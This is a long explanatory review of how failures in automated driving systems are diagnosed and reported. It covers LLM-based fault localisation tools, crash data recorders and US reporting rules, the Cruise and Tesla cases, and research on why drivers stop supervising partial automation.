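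Engineers can use hindsight to show that a forecast was wrong, but not that a better one would have prevented the crash. ACAV also has no category for objects that perception missed, so it could not identify the most obvious explanation for the crash into the unlit car.

### Separating a source from its effects

A recording of that crash might contain several oddities: perception reports the stopped car late, the planner holds its speed for too long, and the car then swerves violently. Zheng and colleagues built HINT, a tool that works out which oddity started a failure, again without re-running the scene. It relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

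HINT turns the recording into a timeline, a bird's-eye view of the traffic and a description in words. A language model proposes possible faults, and the program checks each one against the recording. An important part of this check is whether a module's output makes sense given its input. If the planner's input showed an empty lane, holding speed made sense and is a propagated effect. The swerve is a compensatory response. If the sensors had a clear view of the stopped car, nothing in the perception module's input explains its late report, so perception is the likely source of the failure.

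Once HINT has a suspect module, it searches that module's code. One agent (a language model that carries out a task in steps) reads only the design documents and describes what each part of the module should do. Another reads only the source code and describes what each part does. HINT then ranks the parts by how far the two descriptions differ, giving less weight to differences where the documents give little detail. This search may miss a fault in the specification, because the two descriptions will agree when the code follows a bad rule that is also in the documents.

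Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 planted faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. It identified the right module for eight of the real bugs. Working unaided through the whole process, it placed the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its top five suspects for seven of the nine. Claude Code, a general coding assistant with access to the same failure record, documents and code, did so for five. With only nine bugs, each one changes the result by 11 percentage points.

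HINT assumes that one module is the main cause of each failure, so it does not cover the double fault in the table. The tests included neither perception faults nor failures that appeared more than five seconds after the faulty behaviour.

### Vague tickets at Volvo

All these methods start from a failure that researchers have staged or reproduced in a simulator, usually with a clean record of what happened. Seegers and colleagues instead started from the tickets that staff file when one of Volvo's driverless mining trucks malfunctions. People often write these tickets in the field after the truck has stopped, and the time on the ticket can be several minutes after the fault began. An automated search of the logs requires a time accurate to within a few seconds, and a few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data. Some tickets also include the reporter's theory of the cause, which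 may help or mislead the investigation.

The researchers designed a workflow for a group of language-model agents. One step rewrites the ticket to include only what the reporter observed, not any theories. Another finds the last moment the truck was working normally and the first sign of an error. The system then builds a short timeline of messages, sensor anomalies and state changes from the data around those two moments.

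Several agents then analyse this timeline separately. One builds a fault tree, which starts from the symptom and branches down to the conditions that could have produced it. Another looks for less obvious causes, and a third follows messages through the source code. A fourth checks recent code changes for any that might have introduced the fault. If the ticket contained a theory, another agent receives it and looks for evidence for and against it. The system merges matching explanations and ranks them higher when several agents reached them independently.

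The researchers tested the workflow on 12 solved incidents that they had not used to tune it. For each incident, they restored the code to its state just before the fix and hid everything that came later. They compared the workflow with a single agent that had the same language model and tools. Each could offer three explanations per incident.

| Measure | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module among the top three | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
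| Right file among the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function among the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The workflow located the fault more precisely in four incidents and less precisely in two. Seegers and colleagues concede that a difference of two cases could be ordinary variation between runs, so the individual incidents are more informative than the totals.

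In one of them, a truck was driving under a reduced speed limit towards the edge of a ramp, which represented a drop it had to avoid. It stopped at the edge, but in some repeated runs it drove onto it. The person who reported the failure had noticed the truck briefly exceeding the limit and thought the speed-limit control lacked hysteresis, a gap between the switch-on and switch-off points that stops a system from switching rapidly between two states. The hysteresis was actually missing from the search for undrivable terrain, which ran only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded the limit, the search switched off and the truck failed to detect the edge.

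All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect. In the multi-agent workflow, an agent that had never seen the theory traced the excess speed to the terrain search, but this explanation ranked third because no other agent had found it. The reporter's theory helped in another incident, where only the agent that received it produced the right explanation. Both of the human experts who judged the results gave that explanation full marks.

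### When is a diagnosis correct?

The experts, two engineers from the team that develops the driving software, scored each explanation against the known fix on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the explanation identified the same defect and mechanism. A 4 meant it identified the right defect but described the mechanism incompletely or partly incorrectly. An explanation with that score was still good enough to guide the repair to the right place. A 3 meant it identified a real contributing factor or the right subsystem, but not the defect itself. Seegers and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as acceptance, so nine incidents were accepted and four were not.

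The two experts differed over how complete an explanation has to be, not over which theory was right, since the more lenient one accepted every explanation that the stricter one did. In one incident, a truck being tested on a tilted ramp stopped because a safety check detected that it was leaning too far. After a remote restart, it finished tipping out its load at the same angle. The restart had created a new copy of the safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, by which time the truck had finished. The workflow's first explanation identified the right function and included the restart. One expert gave it a 4 and the other a 3.

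A diagnosis can locate a fault correctly without correctly explaining how it caused the failure. In three incidents, the workflow found the right location, but neither expert accepted its explanation. In another, the fix spread over 17 files and none of the workflow's proposed locations matched it, yet both experts accepted its top explanation.

A partly wrong explanation can still help an engineer who only needs to know where to start looking. Both experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which neither accepted any explanation. But anyone deciding whether the truck can safely return to work needs to know the mechanism behind the failure. In the ramp incident, for example, better speed-limit control might have made the symptom rarer, but the terrain search could still have switched off.

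The experts' disagreement also affects how far to trust accuracy figures from other studies. With only one of its two experts, the Volvo study would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%. Studies that plant faults avoid this problem because the researchers know the answer in advance. But they count a diagnosis as correct when it matches the planted fault, which doesn't test whether an engineer would find the explanation sufficient.

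### End-to-end models

Most of these methods need the outputs that modules pass to each other, and an end-to-end system may not have these outputs. Feng and colleagues state that ROCAS can still identify the object that triggered an end-to-end system's accident, but not a faulty module or setting. Zheng and colleagues also treat end-to-end systems as a different problem.

If an end-to-end model hits the unlit car, engineers can still change the scene by turning on the car's lights, straightening it or moving it to the hard shoulder, and see which changes prevent the crash. After enough runs, they might find that the model fails to brake for unlit cars standing at an angle on dark, fast roads. This identifies the type of scene in which the model fails, but not the faulty part of the model. *CorrectAD*, a system for improving end-to-end planners, likewise describes the kind of scene in which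 the planner failed, then generates more training examples like it.

Engineers can use a diagnosis of this kind to decide what data to add, but it does not show what went wrong inside the model. The model may fail to detect the car, or it may detect the car but give it too little weight when choosing a speed. Engineers who cannot tell which is true have less reason to expect the new training data to also help with a different obstacle, such as an unlit trailer, and have to test the retrained model to find out.

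### From planted faults to faults in service

These methods did no worse on real bugs than on planted faults. HINT placed the faulty class among its top five suspects in 67% of the planted cases and 78% of the real ones, although nine real bugs are too few to show that it does better on them. Wan and colleagues also did at least as well on real bugs as on planted ones.

The bigger gap is between failures researchers can reproduce and those they can't. Zheng and colleagues kept a test case only if the correct version of the software passed and the faulty version failed, and they ran each one at least three times to exclude unstable results. This tests the tool fairly, but it removes the intermittent failures that are hardest to diagnose. The real bugs also came from public records, so someone had already understood and fixed them.

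The Volvo incidents are closer to everyday service because their tickets were vague and their recordings were messy. But they too were solved cases with available recordings, and the researchers chose them for variety. Such recordings leave out some evidence, such as data from other vehicles on the site. The program that builds the timeline looks for abnormal values, so it can also overlook a cause that produces none, such as a message that never arrived. Incidents that Volvo's engineers never explained have no known fix to score an answer against.

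## What can outside investigators find out?

The engineers in those studies had recordings of the drive, and often the source code and a simulator. A police officer who arrives at the crash into the unlit car has two damaged vehicles and perhaps a driver who can't say what the software was doing. How much the officer, a federal investigator or a victim's lawyer can learn about the cause depends on what the car recorded and who can read it.

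### What a car records

Almost every new car in the United States has an event data recorder, usually inside the module that controls the airbags. When it detects a crash, it saves the last few seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking. US rules don't require carmakers to install a recorder, but they specify what an installed one must store. According to the NTSB, the minimum was five seconds of data at two readings a second until December 2024, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, amended the rule to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Police can usually read the recorder with a commercially available tool, but they normally need the car owner's consent or a court order because the data belong to the owner.

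For the crash into the unlit car, the recorder would show a steady 72 km/h and no braking. That would rule out late braking, but the data would look the same whether the perception software missed the stopped car or the planning software discarded it. US rules don't require the recorder to store whether any automation was on.

Even a simple reading from a car's crash recorder can be misleading. In Philadelphia in March 2024, a Ford in BlueCruise mode hit two stationary cars. The recorder in one stationary car showed the driver's seat belt as latched, but police photographs suggested that nobody was wearing it. The other stationary car's recorder saved nothing from the crash because it worked only with the ignition on.

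UN Regulation 157, an international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a separate record of who was in control. The record shows when the system switched on or off, issued a take-over request, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a severe failure in itself, and when the driver overrode it. If it shows a take-over request ten seconds before the impact and no response, investigators will look at the driver and at how the car gave the request. If it shows that the system was active and made no request, the system failed without asking the driver to take over. The record doesn't include what the sensors detected or what the planner decided. The regulation doesn't cover partial automation, and the United States doesn't apply it.

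Investigators can tell a perception fault from a planning fault only by using the maker's logs, which may include camera images, lists of detected objects, messages between modules and the software version. But the maker decides what to store, and outsiders often can't decode the data without its help.

| Record | Who can usually read it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
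| Event data recorder | Police and investigators, with a commercial tool | Speed and braking in the last seconds, sometimes steering | Whether automation was on, and why nobody braked |
| Control record under UN Regulation 157 | Authorities, through a standard interface | Who was in control, and whether the car asked for help | What the software detected and planned |
| Maker's logs | The maker, or others with its help | What each module reported, if the maker stored it | Anything the maker chose not to store |

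### Gaps in Ford's records

The NTSB investigated the Philadelphia crash together with the San Antonio crash of a week earlier. Without Ford's help, neither the NTSB nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford itself had to get a special tool from the supplier of its driver monitoring system to read that system's data.

In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module saved nothing from the crash, so there were no images from the forward camera. The NTSB never found out why. Ford suggested a sudden loss of electrical power, but police photographs and body-camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, which indicates that it still had power. A separate programme that sends BlueCruise data to Ford over the mobile network stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

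In Philadelphia, the module did record the crash, but Ford had designed it to keep only the two seconds before an impact. At 72 mph, a car travels about 65 metres in that time. Another car had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, and two seconds of data were too few to establish whether that car had hidden them from the Ford's sensors until it swerved. The camera images also had very low resolution. Neither Ford recorded whether the function that adapts cruising speed to the speed limit was on, because the company had not designed any of its modules to store that.

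Ford recorded all its automation data voluntarily. In 2017, after investigating a fatal crash involving partial automation in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had asked for federal requirements to record such data. NHTSA planned to consult on adding it to the recorder rule, but dropped the plan in 2025. European Union rules have covered new car models since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, they require a record of the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before an event. The rules don't name partial automation, but they cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

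In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) closed its 2017 requests on data as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them with two new recommendations to NHTSA. It recommended that every new car capable of partial automation have a system that notifies its maker of any crash the maker must report. It also recommended that the event recorder should store four more kinds of data: whether the automation was available, whether it engaged or refused to, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults.

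The second recommendation would let police establish quickly whether the automation was on. They would no longer depend on the maker, because makers must already ensure that a commercial tool can read the recorder. The recommendation would do less to explain a silent failure, which produces no fault message. A recorder with only these four items would show that BlueCruise was active, gave no alert and reported no fault. Investigators still couldn't tell whether the sensors had failed to detect the stationary car or the cruise control had failed to respond to it. The NTSB can only recommend the change, so NHTSA decides whether to adopt it.

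### What companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The version in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named manufacturers and operators, 106 of them in May 2026, and to any crash on a public road in which the automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore report a crash even if the system switched itself off just before impact. An attempt to switch the automation on also counts, even if it failed.

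A company must report such a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to an ADS crash if any vehicle needed towing. The current Order no longer includes towing as a criterion for partial automation, although the NTSB lists it. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something else.

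A company has to act on unverified allegations, including complaints and press reports. Fines for failing to report fully or truthfully can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to change the reporting deadline from five calendar days to five business days, but NHTSA refused.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps these rules unchanged and requests a three-year extension from the White House budget office, which has to approve such data collection. NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November round-up, lists new proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles but none on crash reporting.

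### Crashes that the maker does not know about

The Order requires companies to report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. The car in Philadelphia had automatically called the emergency services, but the data Ford received did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's data programmes don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off, although this is one of the events that make a crash reportable.

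Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, which has a large effect on the crash statistics. The NTSB counted 2,439 Tesla reports of crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Nine other carmakers had each filed fewer than ten. Tesla had learned of 83% of its reported crashes through data sent by the car. Ford filed 35 reports and, according to its records, learned of only two of those crashes this way.

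Tesla's systems may also crash more often or cover more miles, but investigators can't determine this from the reports because the Order doesn't collect mileage. The NTSB considers the gap too large to come from differences between the systems alone and concludes that crashes with partial automation are probably underreported. A carmaker may have few reports because its system is safe or because it doesn't hear about its crashes. NHTSA describes the Order as an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for comparing companies.

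### Why short reports hide causes

Suppose a company reports the crash into the unlit car with the sentence "The vehicle made contact with a stationary vehicle in its lane." That sentence would be true whether the detector missed the car, a filter discarded it, or the brake command was close to zero. If NHTSA searched for similar crashes, it could find dozens reported in the same words despite having different causes, or dozens with a single cause that were described differently.

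The Order requires only enough information for NHTSA to decide which crashes need a closer look, and NHTSA estimates that one report takes about two hours to prepare. Engineers at Volvo had to examine logs and code, and sometimes weigh several competing explanations, to diagnose why a truck had stopped, so a report filed within five days will often precede any diagnosis. The company must update the report if it learns something materially new about certain listed items. Cause is not a separate item on that list, so the company would have to put any explanation in the free-text narrative.

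A company may claim three items as confidential: that narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. A researcher investigating whether a new software version had brought back an old fault would need all three. The company has to mark the specific words in the narrative that it considers confidential, and the public version replaces them with a notice of redaction.

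The reports are also inconsistent. One Ford report lists data sent by the car as its source, but according to its description, the driver told Ford about the crash. For 11 other Ford reports, the public data don't show how Ford found out. NHTSA acknowledges on its website that under earlier versions of the Order, companies sometimes reported partial automation as an ADS or vice versa, which mixes crashes in which a person was supposed to be watching with those in which nobody was supposed to be.

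California has required companies testing automated vehicles there to send its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a report within ten days of a collision, as well as a yearly list of disengagements. Investigators can learn little about causes from these lists, as the entries that Banerjee and colleagues analysed showed. The totals are also a poor measure of safety, because a company can lower its count by testing on easier roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, and faults that nobody notices are not counted. In 2025 the DMV moved to replace the yearly list with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

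### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On that evening in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

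Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors after that impact: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and was wrong about the robotaxi's own position.

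Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the lidar-based object detection had lost track of the woman. The software classified the frontal impact as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic. That is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, provided nobody is under the car. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it tried to move over because the software had placed it in a different lane.

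These errors affected each other. An emergency stop would have been the right response to a frontal impact, and if the software had tracked the woman correctly, there would have been a reason not to move after any type of impact. Exponent could work this out because it had Cruise's data. A witness on the pavement could have seen the car stop and drive on, but could not have known that the software had registered a side impact.

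In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise's statement that a car with the updated software "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. During its investigation, NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified on how well the software avoided collisions with pedestrians. A regulator with legal powers can therefore get much more information from a company than the public crash database contains.

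Cruise's early accounts of the crash did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). On 3 October, its staff met officials and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the car moving off again. In a second investigation that Cruise had commissioned, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had made that part hard or impossible for the officials to see, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned it aloud. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's summary, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting the morning after the crash.

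Quinn Emanuel did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm's report deserves some caution because, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out, its clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. Koopman (2024), whose analysis relies on both this report and Exponent's technical report, notes that Exponent's is public only in redacted form. Luu, who published a detailed summary of the legal report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and probably more open than the conduct at most of the large ones.

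Cruise faced consequences more for leaving out information than for its software faults. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff. At the end of 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

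The public might have learned much less without regulators. An administrative judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, which was considering penalties, ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its settlement papers (Cruise, 2024).

### Tesla's data in the Benavides case

People injured in a crash can ask a court to order the carmaker to hand over its logs, but this works only if the carmaker finds them. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The Tesla's driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

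Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. The company had said it did not have data and video from the seconds before the crash, but a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered them. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had hidden or lost this evidence. Tesla replied that it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data existed. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

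The jury had to divide responsibility for Benavides Leon's death and Angulo's injuries, so its verdict establishes neither that Tesla withheld the data on purpose nor that a particular part of the software was at fault. The dispute shows how much outsiders may have to do to get a maker's logs. The plaintiffs had to hire an expert to prove that the evidence existed, and they got their verdict more than six years after the crash.

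### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have two main reasons for keeping crash data confidential. Detailed logs can reveal to competitors how the software works, where it performs poorly and which version is on the road. Releasing them can also compromise people's privacy, because they may include a driver's face, the places someone visited or the identity of an injured person.

When NHTSA asked for comments this year, Consumer Reports (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among those who raised concerns about redactions or about the accuracy and completeness of the public reports. NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from sharing confidential business information or personal details with anyone else, including state governments. A state deciding whether a driverless service may continue can therefore know less about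 the service's crashes than NHTSA does. NHTSA also said that it allows confidentiality claims for only three items, because police reports usually make the rest public.

The agency rejected calls for independent verification of companies' reports, because this would delay information that it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it checks the reports against police reports, press coverage and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. These checks can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but they are less likely to reveal a wrong explanation of what the software did, because police officers, journalists and car owners don't have the logs either.

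The trade-secret argument is much weaker for a basic control record than for full logs. The times at which a system switched on, gave an alert or reported a fault reveal little about how it works, and recording them requires no video or location data. Such a record would show who was in control, but not why the software failed. Investigators need the detailed logs to determine why, and a company can give those to a regulator or a court in confidence.

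## Why do drivers stop watching a system that usually works?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) criticised the same division of work between person and machine in automated industrial plants, decades before partially automated cars went on sale. She argued that automation can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. The machine takes over routine control, but the operator remains responsible for anything abnormal. The operator therefore spends most of a shift watching for something that hardly ever happens, which people do badly.

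Drivers are now in a similar position. The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* points out that automation keeps increasing while the driver's responsibility and liability stay the same.

A driver supervising a system that usually works can fail in several ways that look alike from outside, because each ends with a late reaction or none. These failures develop over different lengths of time. The driver's understanding of the traffic can weaken as soon as the car takes over, even if the driver keeps looking at the road. Attention can fade within a single drive, and trust builds up over many drives.

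### Attention fades when little happens

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, recommends this passage to anyone planning to rely on a human driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

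Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a driving simulator experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues found it. Participants had to press a button when a vehicle had stopped dangerously in their lane, but not when it had stopped safely. Their performance held steady when they drove manually, but with partial automation they gave more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones. Drowsiness alone would not explain this, since a drowsy person would probably press the button less often.

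The half-hour figure is a poor guide to how long a driver can safely supervise a car. It comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, and a busy motorway gives drivers more to look at. But drivers can also lose track of the traffic within minutes, for reasons that have little to do with fatigue.

### Trust grows with each uneventful trip

Suppose a commuter uses partial automation on the same stretch of motorway twice a day, and the car handles all 40 trips in four working weeks. The driver can reasonably trust the car more after that, but 40 trips are weak evidence. A system that failed dangerously on one trip in 20 would still have about a 13% chance of completing all 40 without a failure. If it did, the driver could not tell it apart from a system that fails on one trip in 20,000.

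Watching also takes effort on every trip and usually brings no visible benefit. A driver who looks at a phone for three seconds and then finds the car still centred in its lane learns that the glance did no harm, and may look away for longer next time.

*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, a simulator study of a Level 3 system, found that with repeated use, drivers trusted the system more and felt less need to monitor it. They paid less attention to the road and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that needed both hands. Level 3 drivers are allowed to do this, but with partial automation the same change in behaviour would leave nobody watching the road.

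The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for such a change on real roads. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that drivers are meant to use with at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts watched video of the drivers on motorways and similar roads and recorded how often they handled a phone, used the car's screen or controls, ate, groomed themselves or did other things that needed their eyes and hands.

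Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of driving time in which the analysts saw this kind of distraction.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
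| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with the system more than tripled in the second fortnight. Growing trust would explain this better than attention fading within a drive, because the average trip included only 13 minutes on these roads. Group A also went from having both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist to 6.2%, while Group B almost never took both hands off.

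From the start, drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. They spent more than twice as long on the roads studied as either of the other groups. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the study, suggest that drivers may become distracted sooner if they drive a lot where the system works well. But group C also had newer software, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, so the trial cannot show which difference mattered.

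The figures for groups A and B are also less reliable than they look. In the second fortnight, group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so its distraction figure of 24.7% represents about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming and doing similar activities. One driver eating a single meal could account for much of that. Group A used the system for one hour in that fortnight, and its overall distraction was not significantly higher than in manual driving. Some cautious drivers may also have stopped using the system after trying it, which would leave more relaxed users in the later figures.

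Another month-long IIHS trial shows that drivers can also adapt in safer ways. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. The car locked drivers out of the system 16 times for staying disengaged too long. Over the month, drivers generally responded faster to the car's attention reminders and had fewer lockouts. People can therefore learn what a monitoring system requires, but a driver who answers every reminder promptly may still look away between them.

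### Awareness weakens when the driver stops acting

A person driving manually has to judge the speed of the car ahead to keep a safe distance. Small steering corrections also give the driver a feel for the wind and the grip of the road. The driver picks up this information just by driving. Once the car handles the steering and speed, the driver has to make a deliberate effort to keep track of the same things, and there is no immediate penalty for failing to.

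Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators. Operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in quickly when automation fails must act on very little information.

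The psychologist Ben Morrison of Macquarie University in Australia says that drivers have seconds to detect a problem and take control, while pilots may have several minutes (quoted in Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

Morrison and his colleague George Nasser had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. They asked the drivers to rate their own situation awareness and measured how far the car travelled before the drivers reacted to hazards. Some hazards were predictable, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and others were sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

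Drivers rated their awareness higher with automation, but for both kinds of hazard the car travelled further before they reacted. The drive was six kilometres, which takes only about seven minutes even at 50 km/h, so the decline in vigilance that develops over half an hour cannot be the main reason for the slower reactions. Participants also had little time to build trust in the system, although they may have arrived with some. The university's announcement does not give the number of participants or the size of the delay, so it supports only the direction of the effect.

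Drivers may feel more aware because they notice more of what is irrelevant to driving. Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested this idea with 27 people, who each made two simulator drives of about ten minutes, one manual and one with partial automation. Billboards beside the road showed well-known logos. After both drives, the researchers gave the participants a surprise memory test that mixed these logos with new ones.

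When the automation was on, participants were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later. The better recognition suggests that they were paying attention to the billboards and not just letting their eyes wander. The researchers suggest that attention shifted towards objects at the edge of the scene, at the expense of supervising the car. This may help to explain the Macquarie result, because a driver who has noticed the scenery and signs could easily feel well informed about the road. But the billboard experiment did not include a failure, so it can't show whether these drivers would have missed one.

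### Why a more reliable system can get a worse response

Suppose a partial automation system makes a dangerous mistake every 50 km. Its driver expects the next one and catches 99 out of 100, so misses one every 5,000 km. The carmaker then improves the software so that it makes a mistake only every 500 km. The driver relaxes and now catches only 80 out of 100. The driver therefore misses one mistake every 2,500 km, twice as often as before the improvement.

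If the carmaker reduces the mistakes to one every 5,000 km and the driver still catches 80 out of 100, the driver misses only one every 25,000 km. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, better software makes the car and driver together less safe only if the share of mistakes the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of mistakes falls. The driver can therefore respond worse to each failure while total crashes fall. The worst case is a system that works well enough for its driver to relax but still needs the driver to catch its mistakes.

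All three mechanisms make drivers respond worse as failures become rarer. Drivers have less to hold their attention, more reason to trust the car, and less need to think about what it will do next. They also get less practice at intervening. The failures that remain may be harder to foresee, because engineers tend to fix the common ones first.

Telling drivers to stay alert may not solve the problem. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) in which drivers using partial automation were told to watch for an unexpected failure. The drivers still took up other activities and then did not recover when the system failed.

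Alerts that the system has reached its limits could make drivers more or less attentive. Regular requests to take back control remind drivers that the software has limits. But drivers may also come to expect a chime before any trouble, even though some failures happen without warning.

### The Utah study found less disengagement

Not all road studies show drivers losing interest. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah studied 30 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan that had it in a test near Salt Lake City, commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, funded the work.

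In the tests, a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a button in response. A driver who is busy with the road should have less attention to spare and press the button later. Participants drove on I-15, a straight and busy interstate, and I-80, which winds through mountains. The table shows their average response times in milliseconds.

| Road and mode | First test | After 6–8 weeks |
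|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 | 419 |
| I-15, partial automation | 476 | 439 |
| I-80, manual | 435 | 434 |
| I-80, partial automation | 483 | 479 |

Drivers responded more slowly with automation on both roads and missed slightly more of the vibrations. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers may have paid more attention to driving when the car was doing part of it. After the weeks of practice, the difference in response time between automated and manual driving shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the I-15 but hardly changed on the I-80. Practice therefore seems to have reduced drivers' attention to automated driving, but only on the easier road.

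This conclusion depends on what a slow button press means. The driver could be busy watching the car or less alert, and a slow response alone cannot show which. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Biondi and colleagues found that performance declined more steeply over time with partial automation, and Jalal Eddine and colleagues treat that decline as a loss of vigilance. The two studies do not directly conflict, because one compared averages and the other followed changes within a drive.

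The Utah team also recorded the drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes. The alpha rhythm becomes stronger when people are less engaged with what they see, so it should have risen if the drivers had stopped watching. It did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, either before or after the weeks of practice. This is evidence against a large loss of visual engagement, but a small loss may have gone undetected, because the brain measures also did not show the differences found in response times.

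Camera footage from the weeks between the tests was less reassuring. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the car issued more warnings as they got used to it. They also did more unrelated things while driving, but this increase was not specific to automated driving, so they may have become comfortable with an unfamiliar car rather than dependent on its automation. The IIHS trial shows some sign of this too, since group C's distraction during manual driving rose from 15.2% to 18.7%. In group B, however, distraction fell during manual driving and rose sharply with Pilot Assist.

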